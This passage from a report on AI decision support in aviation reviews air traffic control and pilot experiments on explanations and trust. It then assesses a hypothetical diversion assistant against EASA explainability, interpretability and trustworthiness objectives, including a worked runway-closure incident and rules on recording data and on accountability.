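| Right advisories accepted | 80 of 90 | 88 of 90 |
| Wrong advisories accepted | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| All advisories accepted | 84 | 95 |
| Correct decisions | 86 | 91 |

A decision is correct if it accepts a right advisory or rejects a wrong one. Explanations raise the number of correct decisions from 86 (80 + 6) to 91 (88 + 3). They also raise acceptance overall, and the number of wrong advisories accepted rises from 4 to 7.

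The number of correct decisions is a weak measure when a system is usually right. Someone who accepted all 100 advisories without reading them would make 90 correct decisions, more than the careful users who had no explanations made.

Which change matters more depends on how severe each kind of mistake is. Suppose rejecting a right advisory does 1 unit of harm and accepting a wrong one does *k* units. The users' mistakes then do 10 + 4*k* units of harm without explanations and 2 + 7*k* with them, so explanations reduce the total only if *k* is below about 2.7. If a tool suggests shortcuts, either mistake might waste a few minutes of fuel, and explanations would be worth having. If a tool separates aircraft, rejecting good advice might take a controller 20 seconds of thought, while accepting a turn towards another aircraft could cause a collision. In that case, the harm from three more wrong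 acceptances far outweighs the benefit of eight more right ones.

Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates people's ability to tell right from wrong from their general willingness to say yes. It measures the ability as

> d′ = z(share of right advisories accepted) − z(share of wrong advisories accepted),

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. In this example d′ is 1.47 without explanations and 1.49 with them, which is practically no change. The explanations made these users more willing to accept advice but hardly any better at judging it. A trial that reported only acceptance, or only correct decisions, would miss this.

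### Advice in the controller's own style

MAHALO, a European research project on air traffic control, tested whether explanations matter more when a system's advice differs from what the controller would have done. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* presents the idea as a grid, in which a system that acts strangely without explanation is "Stupid AI" and one that does the right thing and explains it is "Perfect AI". The grid defines "the right thing" as advice that matches the controller's own strategy, so it doesn't cover cases where the controller's preferred solution is the worse one.

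Westin, Borst and colleagues report the main experiment in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. Thirty-four controllers took part, and the analysis covers 32 of them, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. Those in Italy had an average of 21 years in the job, and those in Sweden had 16.5. Each controller first solved 36 simulated conflicts between pairs of aircraft so that the researchers could record their habits. Four to six weeks later, the controllers supervised an automated agent that detected conflicts and recommended heading changes.

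The advice came from one of three sources:

- **Personal** advice imitated the individual controller.
- **Group** advice came from a neural network trained on the solutions of many controllers.
- **Optimised** advice came from reinforcement learning, which ignored controllers' preferences and tried to keep aircraft apart with little deviation from their routes.

The display also had three levels. The simplest showed only a line for the advised heading. The next added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict, and the fullest added text stating the distance the system aimed to keep between the aircraft. Each controller completed 18 runs, one for each of the nine combinations in each of two conflicts.

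Westin and colleagues recorded seven measures: acceptance, agreement, similarity to the controller's own solution, understanding, workload, response time, and how far the controller changed the planned separation. They found no significant main effect of the display level on any measure. Responses tended to be less favourable as the display revealed more.

The source of the advice mattered, but its effect varied from case to case. The paper gives no standardised effect sizes, but *partial eta squared* can be calculated from its test statistics. This is the share of variation in the ratings that a condition accounts for after excluding other modelled effects.

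| Site and conflict | Result for agreement ratings | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, first conflict | Optimised advice ahead of personal and group | 0.34 |
| Italy, second conflict | No main effect; ratings depended on source and display together | 0.17 |
| Sweden, first conflict | Personal and optimised advice ahead of group | 0.53 |
| Sweden, second conflict | Personal and group advice ahead of optimised | 0.61 |

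These effects are large but inconsistent in direction, partly because "optimised" meant different things at the two sites. In Italy, the optimised model advised 20 seconds into the run and aimed for 6.6 or 7.7 nautical miles between the aircraft. In Sweden, it advised after more than 90 seconds and aimed for about 10.5 nautical miles. The "personal" advice was also less personal than the label suggests. The network could not learn reliably from one person's few solutions, so the researchers constructed the advice by hand from patterns in six attempts at each conflict. In the first Italian conflict, with the simplest display, controllers rated the personal advice as less like their own solution than the optimised advice.

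Controllers also responded faster to personal advice than to group advice in one Swedish conflict. Workload differed by source of advice in one Italian conflict, but the follow-up comparison found no significant difference between any two sources.

The combined effect of source and display in Italy may be due to chance. Four measures were each tested for such an effect in four conflicts, and in 16 tests, chance alone would produce about one result below the 5 per cent threshold.

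The most useful result was that controllers' responses varied with how much separation they normally leave. In the second Italian conflict, with the fullest display, controllers whose habits were close to the optimised advice typically left its separation unchanged, while those whose habits differed more changed it by a median of 2.57 nautical miles. A display that shows the system's target makes it easier for controllers to see that they disagree with it. Westin and colleagues conclude that transparency should support informed decisions and that better understanding need not increase agreement.

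The study could not test whether controllers were right to disagree with an advisory. The paper describes no deliberately wrong advice, so as far as the data show, rejecting an advisory was a matter of preference. Controllers in Italy could alter an advisory but had no button to reject it. Every participant also saw each of the same two conflicts nine times, so explanations had less to add with each repetition.

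The null result also does not prove that the displays had no effect. With 18 participants, a paired comparison has at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is about 0.7 standard deviations or more. The study could easily have missed a smaller effect in either direction.

### Heat maps and storyboards

The ARTIMATION project compared ways of drawing an explanation. Hurter, Degas and colleagues, in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, used a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidate solutions by selecting, combining and altering them, to resolve conflicts between aircraft. They presented its solutions in three forms:

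- The **black box** drew the proposed routes, the instructions to give and the smallest distance between the aircraft.
- The **heat map** added coloured areas that showed where the algorithm had found safe and conflicting routes.
- The **storyboard** presented the solution in steps, with an alternative and the last moment at which the controller could still act.

Twenty-one people took part. The methods section lists 11 experts and 10 students, while the abstract gives 10 experts and 11 students. Seven of the experts were instructors and the other four were former controllers who had moved into research or training. Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied one display for 30 to 60 seconds, drew the solution they wanted and filled in questionnaires. They did this three times with each display, the first as a warm-up.

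Participants understood the plainest display's solutions better than the storyboard's (p = 0.030) and found the plainest display more acceptable than the heat map (p = 0.033) or the storyboard (p < 0.001). In the debriefings, all 11 experts preferred it, mostly because it let them decide faster. Trust did not differ significantly between the three displays. In recordings of brain activity, by contrast, students responded most favourably to the heat map and experts to the storyboard, but none of those differences was significant.

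This does not mean that experts want no explanation. Even the "black box" display showed them the smallest distance between the aircraft and where each would turn, which a controller can check against the traffic. The other two displays showed how the algorithm searched, which matters less to someone who has to issue an instruction. Several participants also worried that the heat map would hide information on the radar screen.

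Students trusted the solutions more than experts did (p = 0.009) and rated every display as more acceptable. Experts tended to compare the proposal with their own plan and assume that theirs was better. Students gave both plans equal weight, and more often said that a proposal different from their own made them doubt themselves. A trial with students alone would probably overstate how readily working controllers accept advice, and could misjudge how often they catch bad advice.

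ARTIMATION also measured performance by opinion, using ratings of statements such as "Using this tool would improve my work performance". Participants drew their own solutions after every display, and the researchers could have scored these for safety and delay, but they reported only ratings and brain activity. The experiment shows which display people preferred after less than two hours, but not which one led to safer instructions.

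### Warnings of a go-around

SafeOPS, another European project, studied predictions of *go-arounds*, in which an arriving aircraft abandons its landing and climbs away, and measured what happened to the traffic. About 3 in every 1,000 approaches end in a go-around, according to *Guidelines on Decision Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Beller, Humm and colleagues, 2022). Most go-arounds are routine, but if another aircraft has just taken off from the same runway and the two routes cross, the tower controller has very little time to separate them.

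Beller, Özer and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Operational Impact of Tactics Enabled by an AI-Based Decision Support*, asked five controllers to handle that situation in a simple simulation of Munich airport. They scripted the warnings, some true and some false, to appear when the arriving aircraft was 6, 4 or 2 nautical miles from the runway. They counted the controller's instructions and other coordinating actions, measured how close the aircraft came to each other, and noted whether each one landed or departed as planned.

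| Distance at which the warning appears | If the aircraft does go around | If it would have landed |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | Closest distance 3,579 m; 6 actions | Normal landing; 3 actions |
| 2 nautical miles | 3,837 m; 6 actions | No change; 3 actions |
| 4 nautical miles | 4,514 m; 4 actions | Controller orders a needless go-around; 4 actions |
| 6 nautical miles | 5,482 m; 5 actions; departure misses its gap | Departure misses its gap; 3 actions |

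Without a warning, the aircraft came within 1.93 nautical miles horizontally while less than 300 metres apart vertically, which is below the required radar separation. Warnings at 4 or 6 miles kept them more than 1,000 metres apart vertically. A warning at 2 miles came too late because the departing aircraft already had permission to take off. False warnings reduced capacity but not separation.

These are single values for each scripted case, reported without the spread between controllers or a significance test. The simulation fixed the aircraft weights, spacing and weather. A later paper, *Subset Simulation Based Operational Risk Assessment of Procedures for Go-Around Handling* (Beller, Özer and colleagues, 2024), assesses the new procedures with a computational method because there had been so few trials with controllers. This method can cover more traffic situations, but it provides little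 evidence about controllers who ignore a warning or come to depend on one.

The trial also left out missed go-arounds, although the project's prototype missed most of them. Its figures for warnings at 4 miles imply that in 100,000 approaches it would flag about 60 of 285 go-arounds, miss 225 and raise 9 false alarms. Beller and colleagues assume that a missed go-around is no worse than having no tool, which is true only if controllers keep watching as closely as before. SafeOPS's *Impact Evaluation of the Developed Decision Support Concept* stresses that controllers should not treat the absence of a warning as a prediction, but those who have seen many correct warnings may well do so.

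Warnings at 4 miles also make it harder for controllers to calibrate their trust. The controller holds the departing aircraft on the runway and orders the arriving one to go around, so the same thing happens whether the warning was true or false. Nobody learns whether the arriving aircraft would have landed, so controllers cannot learn from experience how much to trust the warnings unless someone analyses the flight data afterwards.

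The trial tested predictions without explanations, although the project had computed Shapley values for its model. SafeOPS reports that controllers want to know the cause of a prediction, even though they may lack the time to check it in heavy traffic. For example, if crews have been reporting strong crosswinds and the tool shows wind as the cause, a controller can connect the two. SafeOPS's *Risk Framework for AI-based predictions* recommends making the display of causes optional. It also rates overconfidence in the tool as highly unlikely, but this is an estimate, and the trial did not measure human factors.

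### Pilots who received poor advice

Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, gave airline pilots advice with a hidden flaw, which comes closer to a test of appropriate reliance. Thirty-two pilots, all but two of them first officers, used a diversion assistant on a tablet beside a flight simulator. There were four versions, with eight pilots on each:

- One recommended up to three airports after an emergency.
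- One never recommended an airport, but highlighted possible problems, such as a wet runway, throughout the flight.
- One combined the two.
- One showed only the airport data.

The first scenario was an engine failure in which the assistant gave good advice, so that pilots would begin with some trust in it. In the second, a passenger had a heart attack and the assistant recommended Casablanca, which the researchers expected pilots to dislike. In the third, which contained the trap, Hamburg airport had closed an hour before landing, and the versions of the assistant that made recommendations ranked Hanover first. Hanover is Hamburg's usual alternate and looked good in every column of the table. The assistant did not account for the other flights bound for Hamburg, which would also divert there. Hanover filled up in the real event on which the scenario was based.

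With only eight pilots on each version, the study can't reliably show which of the four best protects pilots from the trap. Hanover was also not plainly wrong, because pilots who asked for their airline's preference heard that it favoured Hanover, Berlin or Düsseldorf. A pilot could therefore choose Hanover for reasons unrelated to the assistant.

The scenario shows a weakness of explanations that faithfulness tests can't detect. The yellow and red highlights explained the recommendations by marking criteria that an airport barely met or failed. They could be entirely correct and still not reveal the problem, because the table had no column for traffic. Some pilots chose by looking for airports without highlights, a habit that misses any factor the system leaves out. The researchers had told every pilot that the AI considered nothing outside the table, but a crew in service might have heard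 this only once, in training two years earlier.

A more recent paper, *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), reports preliminary findings from Project Bluebird, a British research partnership that includes the air traffic company NATS. Controllers thought aloud as they watched and judged two automated agents handling simulated traffic. One agent, Hawk, followed rules and chose one instruction at a time, while the other, Falcon, optimised plans for many aircraft together. The display marked which other aircraft the agent treated as relevant to its decision, and for Falcon it also drew the planned routes. The paper calls the information about relevant aircraft "explainability" and uses "interpretability" for whether the agent's instructions make sense given that information. Both would count as explainability in this report.

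The markings let controllers diagnose mistakes. For example, they saw that Hawk was treating one aircraft as a hazard because another was catching up with it, although the speed difference was only 12 knots. They found Falcon's complete plans informative but "a lot to interpret". Their trust in an agent fell when it repeatedly failed to act early on a pair of aircraft.

A good explanation should lower trust like this if the agent is controlling badly. Procter and colleagues add that a transparent and safe agent can still lose trust because its work falls short of professional standards. Those standards may include safety margins that a simulation doesn't count, or just a preferred style. The paper doesn't report how many controllers took part or how many judgements were correct, so readers can't tell the two apart. An independent assessment of the agent would help, and *Human-in-the-Loop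 Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) proposes testing such agents within a regulated assessment framework.

### A trial that could detect harm

None of these experiments compared how often working professionals accept wrong advice with and without an explanation. A trial that did so for a conflict-resolution tool would need three groups of qualified controllers: one without the tool, one with the tool alone, and one with the tool and its explanations. A fourth group could use the tool with uninformative text as long as the explanations. If that text raised acceptance as much as the real explanations did, the increase would be due to persuasion.

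The researchers have to decide beforehand which advisories are wrong. Zhang and colleagues point out that most diversion decisions have no single right answer, so either an independent panel should classify the advisories or the researchers should plant errors that are beyond dispute, such as a turn that breaks the separation minimum. The errors should also be of different kinds, because an explanation may reveal that the tool used old data but not that it ignored something, as with Hanover. Testing only the first kind would overstate how much the explanation helps.

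The order and frequency of errors matter too. Controllers who see a bad advisory every few minutes will start to check every advisory, which they may not do with a tool that has been right for months. The trial should therefore begin with a long run of sound advisories, and errors should be rare after that.

The first measure is **error detection**. The trial should report the share of correct advisories that pilots and controllers accept and, separately, the share of wrong ones they accept, with the wrong ones grouped by severity.

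**Decision time** also needs to be measured separately for right and wrong advisories. Extra seconds on a wrong advisory may mean that the controller is checking it, but extra seconds on every right one are an unwanted delay.

A second task, such as answering routine radio calls, gives stronger evidence of workload than ratings do, although ratings are easy to collect. Researchers can time the controller's replies and count the requests that go unanswered. If explanations improve decisions about one conflict but the controller misses another, the trial should record both results.

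Detecting whether explanations help would take larger samples than any experiment so far has used. Suppose controllers accept 40 per cent of wrong advisories without explanations, and designers hope explanations will reduce this to 20 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that improvement, a study needs about 82 wrong advisories in each group. If each controller sees four wrong advisories, and decisions by the same controller have a correlation of 0.2, each group needs about 33 controllers.

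Showing that explanations do no harm is harder. If controllers in both groups truly accept 20 per cent of wrong advisories, ruling out an increase of more than five percentage points takes about 790 wrong advisories per group, or more than 300 controllers on the same assumptions. Few applicants could recruit that many. For errors that could cause a collision, using an independent monitor to catch them would be more realistic than trying to prove that controllers will always do so.

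The trial needs to test **performance after the system fails** separately. The researchers switch the tool off without notice during busy traffic, then measure how long controllers take to regain a full picture of the traffic and how many conflicts they miss. They compare both results with those of the group that never had the tool. Participants in ARTIMATION feared this situation. One said he would be reluctant to accept a solution that was not his own, because he might be "out of the loop" and unable to recover quickly.

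Explanations could help by keeping controllers aware of the plan, or do harm by encouraging them to stop planning for themselves. A single session can show the immediate effect, but skills fade over months, so the same controllers should repeat the test after half a year of regular use.

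## One cockpit assistant assessed against all three requirements

Trials with crews show how pilots respond to an assistant, but its maker also needs evidence about the model itself and about conditions too rare to test in any trial. The hypothetical diversion assistant from the earlier examples is simple enough to take through every test. All figures for it are illustrative.

*HARVIS*, by Bejarano, Rodríguez Vázquez and colleagues, presents a similar system, a rerouting assistant that uses deep learning to help a pilot who flies alone. Another, FOR-DEC AI from Kairós Aeroespacial, helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. Ryan reports that it was one of ten finalists from 50 entries in a September competition for aviation AI.

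### The task and the possible harm

When an airliner over Europe cannot continue to its destination, the assistant ranks up to three airports for the two pilots. It uses the aircraft's position, weight and fuel, along with weather reports, runway data and closure notices. The pilots can choose any airport, including one the assistant left out, and they enter the new route themselves.

EASA asks applicants to set all this out in a *concept of operations*. The document lists the users and their expertise, divides the tasks between them and the system, and states the operating limits. It also describes scenarios, including some in which the system performs badly. In its 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA suggests they also ask what the system should not be used for. This assistant, for example, should not be used on a flight with only one airport in reach.

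The assistant fits AI level 1B, because EASA's definition covers any support for choosing between courses of action, even if the system shows only some of the options. The level is less clear if the assistant also loads the chosen route into the flight computer. One note in the guidance allows some automatic action at level 1, but a later passage assigns level 2A to a system that carries out the user's choice. An applicant in doubt has to assume the higher level, so adding this function could make the teamwork objectives apply as well.

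The safety assessment starts with how the assistant can fail. A blank screen does little harm, because the crew can use charts, the radio and the airline's operations centre. An absurd ranking does little more harm, because the crew will ignore it. The dangerous failure is a plausible ranking with an unsuitable airport at the top. If the crew followed it, a flight with fuel for a single approach could crash, while one with two hours of fuel would lose time and money.

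That last case is at least hazardous. It would require assurance level B, which EASA will not accept for learned components at first. The maker therefore restricts the assistant to showing a ranking only when the aircraft can reach at least two suitable airports with 30 minutes of fuel left on landing. The maker argues that a wrong ranking then has major effects at worst, which corresponds to level C. The crew loses nothing from the restriction when only one airport is in reach, since there is nothing to rank.

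Some limits depend on each other, and EASA allows for such linked ranges in the operational domain. A runway of 1,900 metres is long enough for an aircraft that needs 1,800 metres on a dry surface, but too short if a wet surface adds 15 per cent and the aircraft needs 2,070 metres. An airliner at 450 knots covers 150 nautical miles in 20 minutes, so an airport can drop out of reach while the crew is still discussing it. The assistant therefore recalculates every minute, and it withholds the ranking if its airport data are more than 15 minutes old.

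### Nine tests

The table gives each part of the three requirements its own row and test, so a failed test shows which repair is needed.

| Requirement | Wording | Audience | Measure | Pass mark | Evidence | Assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability: comprehension | The display shall state why the first airport ranks above the second, in words that pilots understand within 10 seconds | Crew | Pilots who name the deciding factor | 57 of 60 | Simulator trial | Human-factors specialists from outside the design team |
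| Explainability: error detection | The display shall enable pilots to tell a sound ranking from one that uses outdated data | Crew | Pilots who accept the sound ranking; pilots who question the outdated one | 57 of 60 for each | Simulator trial | The same specialists |
| Explainability: faithfulness | The display shall name the factor that contributes most to the first airport's lead | Crew, investigators | Rankings for which the display names the wrong factor | 0 of 2,995 | Automated reruns with one factor changed at a time | Independent test engineers |
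| Interpretability: prediction | Engineers shall be able to work out the first airport from the printed model | Engineers, authority | Correct answers from 20 engineers with 50 cases each, half of them surprising | 450 of 500 ordinary cases and 450 of 500 surprising ones | Written test, 5 minutes a case | The authority, with engineers who did not build the model |
| Interpretability: tracing | Engineers shall be able to follow a ranking from inputs to result through quantities with a stated meaning | Engineers, authority, investigators | Recorded rankings that engineers reproduce by hand | 59 of 59 | Worked calculations | The authority |
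| Trustworthiness: performance | The assistant shall not put first an airport where the aircraft could not land safely | Authority, airline | Unsafe first choices, judged on the data supplied | 0 of 30,000 overall; 0 of 2,995 in each difficult condition | Replayed and simulated diversions | Independent test engineers |
| Trustworthiness: robustness | Input errors within stated tolerances shall not put an unsafe airport first | Authority, airline | New unsafe first choices after such errors | 0 of 2,995 | Reruns with altered wind, fuel and weight | Independent test engineers |
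| Trustworthiness: monitoring | The assistant shall withhold the ranking if its data are too old or outside the operational design domain | Crew, authority | Faults missed; valid rankings withheld | 0 of 2,995 faults; at most 15 of 3,000 valid rankings | Tests with planted faults | Independent test engineers |
| Trustworthiness: fallback | Without the ranking, a crew shall still choose a suitable airport within 10 minutes | Crew, airline | Crews that do so | 30 of 30 | Simulator sessions in which the assistant fails without notice | Human-factors specialists |

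The pass marks support claims of very different strength. If engineers reproduce all 59 recorded rankings, the authority can be 95 per cent confident that they could reproduce more than 95 per cent of all rankings. If all 30 crews cope without the assistant, it can be equally confident only that more than about 90 per cent of all crews would. If there is no unsafe first choice in 30,000 diversions, the true rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. If crews ask for a ranking once in 1,000 flight hours, that rate would mean less than one unsafe first choice in 10 million hours, well within the usual limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour for major failures.

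That margin is smaller than it appears because diversions happen in clusters. If fog covers western France one evening, 40 crews might ask for a ranking within an hour, all with the same bad forecast. In the test set, those 40 cases would provide little more evidence than one. The maker should draw the 30,000 diversions from many days and regions, and report how many separate weather situations they cover.

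The performance and robustness rows cover different kinds of uncertainty. A wind reading that is three knots off is random error, which more training data will not remove, so the maker has to show that the ranking tolerates it. A model trained on very few cases with icy runways lacks knowledge that more data can supply. Separate results for icy runways would reveal that gap, which an overall figure could hide.

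EASA wants applicants to involve representatives of the end users, in this case pilots, in planning, design, validation and certification. But pilots who helped design the display already know what it means, so the maker needs 60 others for the trial. EASA also suggests asking what the authority can review directly and what may need independent assessment. An authority's engineers can work through a printed model themselves, but few authorities could run 30 crews through a simulator for every product.

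### Three designs

A **neural network** with two million weights ranks airports very accurately. The crew sees three names and nothing else.

A **persuasive explainer** uses a language model to choose the ranking and write the reasons for it. Its text is fluent, follows the FOR-DEC sequence that crews know from training, and is worded just as confidently when the ranking is wrong as when it is right.

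A scorecard excludes any airport that is closed or out of reach, or whose runway is too short for the aircraft. Each remaining airport starts with 100 points and loses one for every minute of flight and two for every knot of crosswind above 20. The display shows the largest difference in points. However, the scorecard checks runway length against the landing distance for a dry surface and has no input for a wet one.

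| Test | Neural network | Persuasive explainer | Scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Fail: 11 of 60 | Pass: 59 | Pass: 58 |
| Error detection | Fail: 58 accept the sound ranking, 9 question the outdated one | Fail: 60 and 21 | Pass: 58 and 57 |
| Faithfulness | Fail: no explanation to test | Fail: wrong factor in 412 of 2,995 | Pass: none wrong |
| Prediction | Fail: 430 ordinary cases, 90 surprising ones | Fail: 410 and 75 | Pass: 494 and 481 |
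| Tracing | Fail: 0 of 59 | Fail: 0 | Pass: 59 |
| Performance | Pass: no unsafe first choices | Fail: 36 in 30,000 | Fail: 84 in 30,000, all on wet runways |
| Robustness | Pass | Fail: 9 new unsafe choices | Pass |
| Monitoring | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Fallback | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Repair, in working days | 80 for the display; 300 more for a readable model | 350 | 25 |

The scorecard passes eight tests and the neural network four, but only the scorecard sends aircraft to runways where they cannot stop. Nobody should add up or average the passes, because a maker could then use a pleasant display to offset a fatal flaw in the ranking.

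Without the surprising cases, the network would have scored 86 per cent on the prediction test and nearly passed, because engineers can guess what a sensible system would choose.

The quicker way to repair the network is to show the crew a reason for its ranking, after the software has checked that reason against the model. This might take 80 days, plus another trial with 60 pilots, and could bring the network up to standard on all three explainability rows, but it would leave the two interpretability rows unchanged. A readable replacement would take perhaps 300 days more, might rank airports less accurately, and would need every trustworthiness test repeated. EASA does not require a readable model, so an authority could accept the network with its monitor and a proven fallback. An airline that wants its own engineers to understand the product could still insist on the replacement.

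The explainer does best with pilots, the people most likely to buy it. All 60 pilots accepted its sound ranking and 59 understood its reasons, but 39 also failed to question a ranking based on outdated data. Experience in service would not correct their opinion quickly, because a pilot who asks for 20 rankings in a career has about a 2 per cent chance of ever seeing an unsafe first choice. Making the text sound less certain would take little work, but it would not fix the wrong rankings or the false reasons. To fix those, the maker has to move the ranking from the language model to a program that engineers can test, and fill in the reasons from that program's figures. That is close to building a new product, which is why the work would take 350 days.

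Kairós says its software is meant to let the crew trace its reasoning, according to Ryan, whose article gives the company's description but no test results. Applying the faithfulness and tracing rows would test that claim.

The 84 failures occurred because the scorecard has no input for runway conditions, and a network without data on wet runways would have failed as well. The failures are therefore not an example of the weakness Delseny and colleagues describe when they list linear models as easy to interpret but poor at complex problems. The maker has to find a reliable source of runway conditions, add the longer landing distance for wet runways and rerun the automated tests, which might take 25 days.

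The simulator trial did not test for this fault because its only planted error was outdated data. The trial needs a third ranking that ignores something the crew has just heard by radio, such as a report of standing water on the runway.

### A runway closes

Suppose that the maker repairs the scorecard, it passes all nine tests, and an airline puts it into service. One afternoon, this happens:

- **14:02.** The assistant receives an update that lists Bordeaux as open.
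- **14:06.** An aircraft bursts a tyre at Bordeaux and blocks the runway. The other runway is already out of use for repairs, so the airport closes.
- **14:09.** A crew that has been waiting for fog to clear at its destination asks for a ranking. Bordeaux comes first, 18 minutes away, and Toulouse second, 32 minutes away.
- **14:10.** The captain chooses Bordeaux.
- **14:12.** A new update still lists Bordeaux as open, because the airport has not yet issued its notice of closure.
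- **14:19.** A controller tells the crew that Bordeaux is closed. They turn towards Toulouse and declare a fuel emergency.
- **14:47.** They land safely with fuel for 26 minutes. If they had flown straight to Toulouse from 14:10, they would have landed at 14:42 with fuel for 31.

Bordeaux scores 82, with an 18-minute flight and a light crosswind. Toulouse scores 60, losing 32 points for its 32-minute flight and 8 for a 24-knot crosswind. The display shows "Bordeaux before Toulouse: 18 against 32 minutes, runway status 14:02". This explanation is faithful because flight time accounts for 14 of the 22 points between them. The model also worked as its makers intended, but the recommendation was wrong because one of the inputs was wrong.

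None of the nine tests could have caught this. The performance test evaluates a ranking against the data supplied, and the monitor checks only how old the data are. At 14:09 the runway status was seven minutes old, well within the 15-minute limit. A five-minute limit would have withheld this ranking, but with updates every ten minutes it would also withhold about half of all others. It would still have allowed Bordeaux to be ranked at 14:12, because the update that arrived then was also wrong. As with the 737 MAX, the fault is in the requirements. A better requirement would be for the display to add "confirm runway with controller" and for the airline to train crews to do so before they commit. The call takes about 20 seconds. At 14:10 it might have saved about five minutes of fuel, if the controller could get an answer from Bordeaux at once.

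The crew's knowledge depended on the display. The scorecard showed the time of the runway status, so they could tell that nobody had confirmed it for seven minutes, but not that the runway had closed. With the neural network, they would have seen only "Bordeaux". The persuasive explainer might have displayed "Bordeaux is open and is your closest option", which would have falsely presented the open status as current and given the crew nothing to prompt a check.

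The captain can justify the choice by citing what was known at 14:10. Bordeaux was much closer, the latest report listed it as open, and the weather was good. Saying that the assistant ranked Bordeaux first would not justify the choice, because it gives no fact about the airport. If the airline's procedure already required crews to confirm the runway with the controller, the captain would also have to explain why nobody did.

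### What EXP-08 and EXP-09 require

A landing with less fuel than the final reserve calls for an investigation, and investigators need to know what the assistant received, calculated and displayed. Two objectives in Issue 02 of EASA's *Concept Paper* provide for this.

Under EXP-08, the applicant records the results from the EXP-05 to EXP-07 monitors on inputs, outputs and confidence. For this flight, the record would show that every check passed at 14:09. Investigators would then know early on to look for a fault in the incoming data or in the limits.

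Under EXP-09, the applicant provides the means to record and retrieve the data needed to explain afterwards how the system behaved and interacted with the user. Recording starts automatically, no later than the system does, and continues while the system operates. EASA describes three uses for the data.

| Use | Who does it | A question after the Bordeaux event | Crash-protected recorder |
|---|---|---|---|
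| Monitoring safe use | The airline | How often do crews choose an airport without confirming its runway? | Not needed |
| Continuous safety assessment | The maker | How often does the runway status turn out to be wrong? | Not needed |
| Accident or incident investigation | The official safety investigators | What did the assistant receive and show, and what did the crew do next? | Needed on aircraft |

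For the first two uses, the data have to show the type, time and severity of each deviation, as well as trends over months. One case involving a closed runway may be bad luck, but if the maker finds 30 in a year, notices are being supplied too slowly for this purpose.

For an accident, the data have to show the order of inputs and outputs, any unexpected behaviour, and where communication between the crew and the system broke down. EASA notes that this may mean recording voices, or images of what users did at their workstation. On an aircraft, the memory has to survive a crash and hold its data for long periods without power. The applicant also supplies ways to find the memory and to read it if it is damaged.

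The wording leaves a gap between the two objectives. EXP-08 adds the monitor reports to the data for routine monitoring, which needs no crash protection, so a maker could keep them in ordinary memory and lose them in an accident they would help explain. The accident provisions are probably meant to include these reports, since they cover any unexpected behaviour relevant to the event. Naming the reports in the requirement for the protected recorder would still be safer.

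This system needs little storage. Thirty four-byte values for each of 40 airports take up 4,800 bytes, which comes to less than 3 megabytes if they are saved once a minute for ten hours. By comparison, a runway detector that takes 30 colour pictures a second, each 512 pixels square, would produce about 85 gigabytes an hour before compression, so its maker would have to decide what to leave out. The assistant also does not need its own recorder, as EASA says it is often preferable to send the data to a dedicated recording system.

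Investigators may be unable to retrieve usable data even when the memory survives. Raw recorder data are long strings of binary numbers, and investigators need documents that relate each number to a quantity and a unit. This problem already affects ordinary flight recorders. Ireland's Air Accident Investigation Unit, AAIU (2025), sent the European agency a safety recommendation about it. In an intermediate reply in January 2026, the agency said it was well aware of the problem and had addressed it in a 2019 proposal, which aimed in part to ensure that raw data can be converted into flight parameters. For a learned model, investigators also need the version used on the flight, its airport database, and a computer that can run the model with that database.

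### What a replay cannot show

With those items, investigators can replay the 14:09 recommendation and see the assistant rank Bordeaux first again. With the scorecard, they can also calculate the scores by hand. Reading its rules would show them that, for every airport in Europe, the scorecard excludes the airport if it is closed but has no rule for when its status is unconfirmed.

If the neural network had been on board, a replay would give the same ranking of airports but no reason for it. Investigators could still test how the ranking responds to changes in the input. If they changed Bordeaux's status to "closed" and Toulouse moved to the top, they would know that the status affects the ranking. If they then deleted the status and Bordeaux stayed first, the network would appear to treat an airport with no status as open. That finding would be valuable, but it would hold only for this airport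 on this afternoon. To learn whether the network does the same elsewhere, they would have to repeat the experiment for many airports and conditions, and even then they could not say which of the two million weights produce this behavior.

Language models commonly pick each word partly at random, so running the persuasive explainer again could produce a different ranking with different reasons. To reproduce the first answer, the maker would have to record the random settings and everything the model had read earlier in the flight. The text the crew saw is essential to the record because it may have influenced them, but investigators should not treat it as an account of how the model chose Bordeaux.

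None of the designs records what the pilots noticed. The data can prove that "runway status 14:02" was on the screen for 40 seconds, but not that either pilot noticed it. The voice recorder may help if the pilots discussed it, and the interviews will help if their memories are accurate.

### Who answers for the choice

EASA regards accountability as unchanged from current practice at AI levels 1 and 2. At level 1 the end user makes every decision, and at level 2 the end user remains accountable for the operation even when the system acts by itself. The captain is therefore accountable for the choice of Bordeaux, just as if the crew had worked it out from a chart. EASA expects to revisit accountability for level 3, where the system has full authority.

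The purpose of the official investigation is to prevent another accident, not to decide whether the captain was to blame. EASA distinguishes it from judicial and other inquiries that may use some of the same facts. The captain is accountable, but the maker is also accountable for a monitor that treats a recent message as a correct one, and the airline for whether it trains its crews to confirm the runway.

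Leaving responsibility with the pilot is fair only if the pilot has the means to exercise it. EASA makes a similar point when it warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations as well as normal ones. Ryan quotes Kairós as saying that with its system "the pilot remains the decision-maker". This agrees with EASA's position on who is responsible, but does not establish whether pilots can overrule the system when it is wrong. The evidence on that comes from the error-detection test. With the persuasive explainer, 39 of 60 pilots would have been accountable for accepting an error that its display had given them little chance of noticing.

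An airline can also make it harder for pilots to reject the system's ranking without changing the software. Suppose its manual requires crews to fly to the first-ranked airport unless they give a written reason for choosing another. The system stays at level 1B, because the level depends on what the system can do, not on how an airline uses it. But a captain who is short of fuel and time now needs a strong reason to disagree, and the concept of operations that the authority approved no longer describes how crews work. The authority should therefore read the airline's manual as well as the maker's test results.
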